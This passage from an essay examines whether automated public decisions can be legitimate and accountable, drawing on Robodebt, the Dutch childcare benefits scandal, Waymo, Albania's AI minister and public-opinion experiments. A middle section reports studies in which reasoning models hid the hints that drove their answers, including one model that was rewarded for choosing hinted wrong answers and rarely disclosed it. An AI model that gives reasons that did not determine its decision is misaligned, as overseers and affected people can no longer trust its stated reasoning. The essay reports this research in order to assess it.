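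Suppose two judges send similar defendants to prison for ten years. The first reads out the sentence that a system recommends and signs the order. The second studies the file, hears the defendant, and decides on ten years before learning that the system recommends the same sentence. In Susienka's view, only the second judge shows the defendant proper respect, because the first merely reports a result. She doubts that people with the power to overrule a system would often use it, so a law requiring a human signature would not secure that respect.

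The defendants may not be able to tell these judges apart, since both look and sound the same in court. It is therefore hard to base a legal right on what the judge feels. The law could instead require outward signs of a real decision. For example, the judge might have to answer the defendant's main arguments in her own words and record a provisional sentence before seeing the system's. Many human officials would fail such a test even without AI. A clerk who gets through a hundred files a day with a checklist probably feels little of the moral weight of each decision either.

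Insisting on a human decision may also do too much harm. If judges wrongly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants and a system would wrongly jail 20, keeping the judges sends 30 more people to prison by mistake. Those 30 would probably give up the recognition to be free. Susienka accepts that such trade-offs can favour AI, and would let people choose an AI judge. A compromise for the aid office would be to let the system approve claims but never refuse them, since few people want a human to bear the moral weight of a decision to send them money.

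### The rule against later rationalisations

An official who signs the system's refusal and then writes the letter explaining it may give a good reason that had nothing to do with the decision. American administrative law has a rule against something similar. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on at the time. The agency's lawyers cannot defend the decision on better grounds they think of after someone sues.

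Courts can also reject a reason that an agency gave at the time if it was a pretext. The Trump administration said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court found that this explanation did not match the evidence of how the commerce secretary had made his decision, and it sent the matter back to his department. Such cases are rare because judges usually rely on the written record and presume that officials acted in good faith, rather than question them about their private thoughts.

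Whether an AI system could satisfy this rule depends on how it produces its reasons. If a program refuses everyone above a fixed income limit, "your income is above the limit" is the actual reason. A more opaque system may need a second, simpler model to explain it. Pamuk points out that this second model only approximates the original, and that its builders can emphasise some factors and hide others. Its explanations, like those of a lawyer who took no part in the agency's decision, may not be the actual reasons.

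A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives an answer. This at least produces a record from the time of the decision, which the ministry could adopt as its own and which would probably satisfy the letter of the *Chenery* rule. But a court should accept that record only if the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer.

### How often models reveal what determined their answers

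Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when it saw the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was about 40% longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned using it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest.

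In another of their experiments, a model was rewarded during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. An aid system might similarly refuse someone because an official had written "probably lying" on her file, and then produce a page of reasoning about her income.

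Models do much better in tests without planted hints. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, which suggests that it was defending an answer it already favoured. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself systematically on 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only 0.04% when it reasoned at length. The same Claude model usually did not mention the planted hints in the earlier tests, so no single figure can describe how honest a model's reasoning is.

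The reliability of a model's stated reasoning probably depends on how difficult the task is. In 2025 the research organisation METR repeated the hint experiment with clues that the models had to work through before they could use them, and found that the models nearly always revealed what they were doing. This suggests that an aid system's reasoning would be fairly reliable when it adds up a year of irregular wages, but less reliable when an applicant's name biases its decision.

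In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) told models to follow restrictions such as avoiding particular words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied about 3% of the time in its reasoning, compared with about 62% in its final answers. This suggests that a model cannot easily alter its reasoning to please a reader. A court should therefore ask for the reasoning itself, not just the letter the system wrote afterwards.

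Newer models have replaced all of these, so a ministry would have to test its own. It could also test individual refusals. If the system refuses Grant's sister, an official can change "Grant" to "Peter" on the bank statement and run the application again. If the system now approves it, the name made the difference, whatever reason the model wrote.

### How well people know their own reasons

Nobody can rerun an official's decision with one word changed, and people are often wrong about why they decided something. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

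Officials seem to have the same difficulty explaining their legal decisions as people have explaining their choice of stockings, though the two kinds of decision are not much alike. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami observed bail hearings in two London courts and reported the results in 2003. A simple rule predicted roughly nine out of ten decisions, based on whether the prosecution, an earlier court or the police had already asked for or imposed restrictions on the defendant. Magistrates usually say that they weigh all the evidence in each case. They may believe this, so their reports would mislead a court even if nobody lied.

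It is hard to say whether people or models are worse at this, because nobody has given magistrates and models the same test. Lazar thinks the comparison matters less than it seems. Officials can show what evidence they used, which procedure they followed and whether they treated similar cases alike, without much insight into their own minds. A ministry could require the same of an AI system.

Giving a reason also commits the person who gives it. If an official tells one applicant that loans do not count as income, the next applicant with a loan can hold the office to that, whatever the official was thinking. A reason generated by a model commits nobody unless the ministry adopts it and applies it to later claims. So the ministry should give Grant's sister a reason only if it has checked that the system really used it and is prepared to stand by it. If the ministry wrote that public grants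 count as income and that she had received one, she could accept the rule and point out that Grant is her brother's name.

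## Automated public decisions in practice and how the public judges them

Governments have already automated decisions much like those of the imaginary aid office, and two of these schemes, in Australia and the Netherlands, became national scandals. Investigators found many people at fault, including ministers, which counts against the objection that automation leaves nobody to blame.

### Robodebt

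Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services claimed back welfare payments through an automated scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. The law based each payment on what a person had earned in that fortnight, but tax office records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. If those records did not match the earnings the person had reported, and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly across the period.

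Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and lives on benefits for the other half. His employer reports $13,000, which the system divides by 26 to get $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the department appears to have overpaid him by $200 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits. He gets a bill for $2,600, although he truthfully reported that he was earning nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford (2021), in *Debt by design*, notes that about half of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

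Deanna Amato, whose case ended the practice, was a student working in a café. According to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), the café paid her $24,811 in the year to June 2012. The department averaged this to about $954 a fortnight and applied that figure to the 14 weeks in which she was entitled to a student allowance. It wrote to her at an address she had left three years earlier. She first learned that she supposedly owed more than $3,200 when the government took her tax refund. After she sued, the department collected better information about her pay and cut the debt to $1.48.

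Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Reviews rose from 20,000 to nearly 800,000 in a year.

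Putting a human back into the process did not solve the problem. By the time the department reached Amato's file, its procedures required an officer to consider each case in which the person had not replied. Officers left her two telephone messages on consecutive days, and an officer applied the averaged figure less than an hour after the second. The manual did not allow officers to use the income she had reported at the time unless they could verify it in conversation with her. The important choice was the averaging rule, which the officer could not change. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for relying on someone who reviews results after others have made the important choices.

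Australian law allowed computers to make social security decisions, but it did not allow this method of calculating a debt. Officials had many chances to stop using it.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers say averaging may conflict with the law | The proposal to cabinet does not mention averaging |
| April to September 2017 | A tribunal member rules in five cases that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The department corrects individual debts but keeps averaging |
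| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice says averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers say averaging cannot prove the debt in a case before the Federal Court | The department reduces that debt to nil, which avoids a ruling |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General says averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government concedes Amato's case and stops relying on averaging in November |

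By then, the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it. Beach (2026) gives these figures in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest compensation.

Formally, the people in charge were accountable to several bodies. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, had to answer to cabinet and parliament. In February 2015 he signed a document saying that the scheme would need a change in the law. The proposal he took to cabinet soon afterwards said, falsely, that the way the department assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission found that cabinet was misled because Morrison did not ask why the legal advice had apparently been reversed. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave him a false explanation, and he reported that the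 scheme raised accurate debts. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The tribunal did not publish its first-level rulings, which made them easier to ignore.

### What Robodebt's victims and authors received

In 2020 the government agreed to repay the money and cancel the remaining debts, and it later paid about $112 million to settle a class action. The Royal Commission began in August 2022, after a change of government, and made thousands of documents public. Many had not been available to the claimants' lawyers, and they supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, with up to $475 million in compensation. Some of it will go to people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

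This is good evidence for the value of answerability. Nobody was punished because of the documents, but they led to a settlement more than four times as large as the first. Redress has still been slow and modest. The fixed payments are $1,000 or $1,750, and the Department of Social Services expected to make the first ones before the end of 2026, seven years after the government gave up averaging (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme has cost the government more than $2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

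The consequences for individuals were light. The Royal Commission referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found in March 2026 that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one had intentionally misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The NACC referred neither to prosecutors because there was not enough admissible evidence. It cleared Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018, of corruption. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

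A separate inquiry found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that former heads of agencies could be investigated and receive a formal disciplinary finding. It also recommended that departments make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and proposed a body with the power to audit such systems.

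### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and works out the exact amount later. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to choose which applications its staff should check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the model had used whether applicants had Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The model's output was only advice, and officials decided what to do about the parents it selected.

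Much of the harm came from a rule that officials applied. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax administration could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of her own share might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019. Officials also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters.

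The finance ministry's junior minister was accountable to parliament for all this. The facts came out because a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept fighting for parents who used one childminding agency, and because journalists and a few members of parliament took up the story. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of these families and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, wrote a memo advising that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020.

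That December, a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict law and demanded a crackdown on fraud. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Rutte's party won the election, and he stayed in office. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another.

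Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000, far more than most Robodebt victims will get, though many parents waited years for a decision on their claims. In 2024 Palmen joined the government as the junior minister in charge of compensation.

### People who could have answered but did not have to

Neither scandal fits the claim that automation leaves no one to blame. In both countries, lawyers had told officials that they were probably acting unlawfully, and the officials carried on. Both countries lacked a forum that could get honest answers and act on them in time. The Australian tribunal could correct individual debts but not stop the scheme, the Ombudsman relied on information from the department he was investigating, and the Dutch court agreed with the tax administration.

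Finding someone to blame for each decision would have done little good. The officer who raised Amato's debt was easy to identify but was following the manual, and another officer would have done the same. The people worth questioning were those who wrote the rule and kept it after the warnings.

Someone who thinks accountability requires a blameable agent could reply that scandals are a biased sample, because an error becomes a scandal partly when journalists or lawyers can show that somebody behaved badly. If an opaque system wrongly refuses a few hundred people and nobody was careless, there may be no leaked memo and no inquiry. This is a fair objection to using these cases as evidence that responsibility gaps are rare, but they still show that some of the gravest injustices blamed on automation had nothing to do with such gaps.

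Automation still made Robodebt worse. Officers working by hand could not have sent 20,000 notices a week, and they would have spoken to many of the people concerned. This partly supports Livermore's view that human officials protect the public by slowing the state down. But when Colleen Taylor, an officer who worked on the scheme, warned senior managers that it was wrong, they kept it going. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, but feedback is of limited use if managers are free to ignore it.

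Santoro would move accountability to before a system is used. Governments would set limits, such as what the system may optimise and when it must stop, and suppliers would have to prove that it stays within them. This would help with systems that work as designed but pursue the wrong aims. But Robodebt already had such a limit, since the Social Security Act required officials to look at each fortnight's income. When limits are set in advance, someone outside the department must also be able to check whether the department is keeping to them.

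The same agency, now called Services Australia, handled a later problem better. In a separate practice, it had spread income across payment periods in ways the law did not permit. Anderson, in *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*, reports that the tribunal sent some debts back for recalculation, which raised doubts about whether the practice was lawful. In February 2023 the agency and its parent department told the Ombudsman about the problem, and the agency paused about 13,000 reviews while they took legal advice. The Royal Commission was holding hearings at the time, which may have made them take the problem more seriously.

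### Waymo and the missing driver

A driverless taxi is closer to a case where nobody is accountable. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice instead.

On 11 November 2026 the state went further than notices and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

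California sanctioned an institution, so it only had to judge that Waymo's cars were not yet fit for freeways. It did not have to identify an engineer who had made a mistake, or decide whether anyone could have foreseen how the cars would behave at a closed road. Waymo loses business until it satisfies the regulator, so it has a strong reason to find the fault.

Waymo's safety record makes the decision harder to assess. The company found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Someone who judges legitimacy by outcomes might object that the ban will injure people by putting human drivers back on the freeway. But the figure doesn't settle how safe the cars are on freeways, because Waymo probably drove most of those miles on other roads. It opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and its figures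 run to June 2026. The cars could also have a good average record and still have a fault that is dangerous in rare situations.

Australia took more than four years to stop Robodebt, although there were plenty of people to blame. One reason is that the government had counted on the money from Robodebt, whereas Waymo answers to a regulator that gains nothing from its errors. Waymo's errors also happened in public, in front of police officers, while people learned of Robodebt's through private letters and often assumed that the government must be right. A ministry that automates its own decisions therefore needs an outside body that can suspend the system, as California suspended Waymo's freeway service.

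### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to have gone furthest in giving public office to an AI system. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a digital avatar, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella was to oversee public procurement, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The state's information agency built the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

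Diella's legal position was doubtful from the start. Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* reports that analysts read the president's decree as giving Rama authority over Diella's "creation and functioning". The president avoided calling the role a ministerial post. In a speech to parliament a week later, the avatar argued that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). That may be so, but parliaments question ministers so that they can judge them and, if necessary, remove them, and Diella would lose nothing by being removed.

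More than a year later, it still seems that Diella is mainly a public face for the policy and that human officials award the contracts. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci* reports that in November 2026 Diella, whom the Albanian press still calls a minister, presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message. Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, which will soon join the new system. MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated statement from the government's information service, quotes the human economy minister as aiming to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

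Those officials and Rama therefore answer for procurement, much as they did before. A company that loses a tender can complain to Albania's Public Procurement Commission, and parliament can question Rama or vote his government out. People can also sue the government over Diella. The actor Anila Bisha has done so, saying she never agreed to the use of her face and voice for the avatar (Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

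Diella's ministerial title could confuse people about who is responsible. If a minister can say that Diella chose the supplier, Albania will have created an ethics sink at cabinet level. Using a system that cannot take bribes does not make procurement honest, because the people who build it have interests of their own. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders.

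### Experiments on perceived legitimacy

*When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a vignette experiment on whom the public would want to answer for an AI system. Participants read short descriptions of an imaginary public decision supported by AI. The descriptions varied in who gave an account of the decision (the AI system, the officials who operated it or the developers who built it) and who received that account (citizens, political leaders or experts). Participants thought it more legitimate for humans to give the account than for the AI system, and they preferred officials to developers. They also preferred that the account be given to citizens rather than to political leaders or experts.

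The preference for citizens fits the idea that a department must answer to the applicant and not just to its minister. The preference for operators is more awkward, because the person the public would most like to hear from may not be able to explain what went wrong. The officer in Amato's case could have described every step they took, but could not have justified averaging.

Other experiments compare the deciders themselves. In the most direct comparison, *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. People thought the existing arrangement, politicians alone, gave citizens the most say, but they rated politicians and AI together just as highly on the quality of the process and the results. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.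 In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, however, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) found that people generally saw judges as more legitimate when they relied on their own expertise in bail and sentencing than when they relied on AI.

In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept less accurate welfare decisions from AI in return for a shorter wait. Most would accept a modest loss of accuracy, but claimants were less willing than non-claimants to have AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the researchers paid them for correct guesses.

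Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had people read descriptions of AI used in taxation, welfare and policing. When people read about efficiency gains, they trusted the institutions more but felt that citizens had less control. When the descriptions drew attention to risks, such as decisions that are hard to challenge or delegation that is hard to reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A government could therefore win public support for an AI system by not mentioning how hard it would be to remove.

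### What these results can show about legitimacy

None of these experiments measures whether anyone is entitled to decide. If a poll in 2016 had found that 80% of Australians approved of Robodebt, the government would still have had no right to claim money that people did not owe. Conversely, the memory of such a scandal may lead people to reject a new system that is lawful, accurate and easy to challenge.

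Perceived legitimacy matters for practical reasons. Abiri points out that governments depend on voluntary compliance and cooperation, and that good performance does not guarantee either. If claimants distrust a ministry's system, people who qualify for aid may stop applying. That would be a bad outcome even if the distrust were unfounded, so anyone who judges legitimacy by results has to take it into account.

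The experiments can also test factual claims that philosophers rely on. Christiano thinks people must be able to see that others treat them as equals, and researchers could check whether applicants can see this when a machine decides. On a procedural account, it matters whether voters who approved a delegation knew it would be hard to reverse. The study by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that people judge a delegation differently when they know this.

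Average public opinion mostly reflects the views of people who will never apply for aid, and Dong and colleagues show that these people cannot simply imagine what claimants would accept. Claimants should still not have a veto over every system, since taxpayers have a legitimate interest in what it costs. But a ministry that cites public support for its system should report how many of the system's supporters have ever depended on such a decision.

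Another weakness of short descriptions is that their readers have no money at stake. Amato, by contrast, objected to averaging after she found that her tax refund had gone. A more revealing experiment would give real claimants practice decisions, some containing a mistake like the one about Grant, and record how many noticed it, whom they contacted and whether they got it corrected. The results could differ greatly from what the same people say when asked whether they trust AI.
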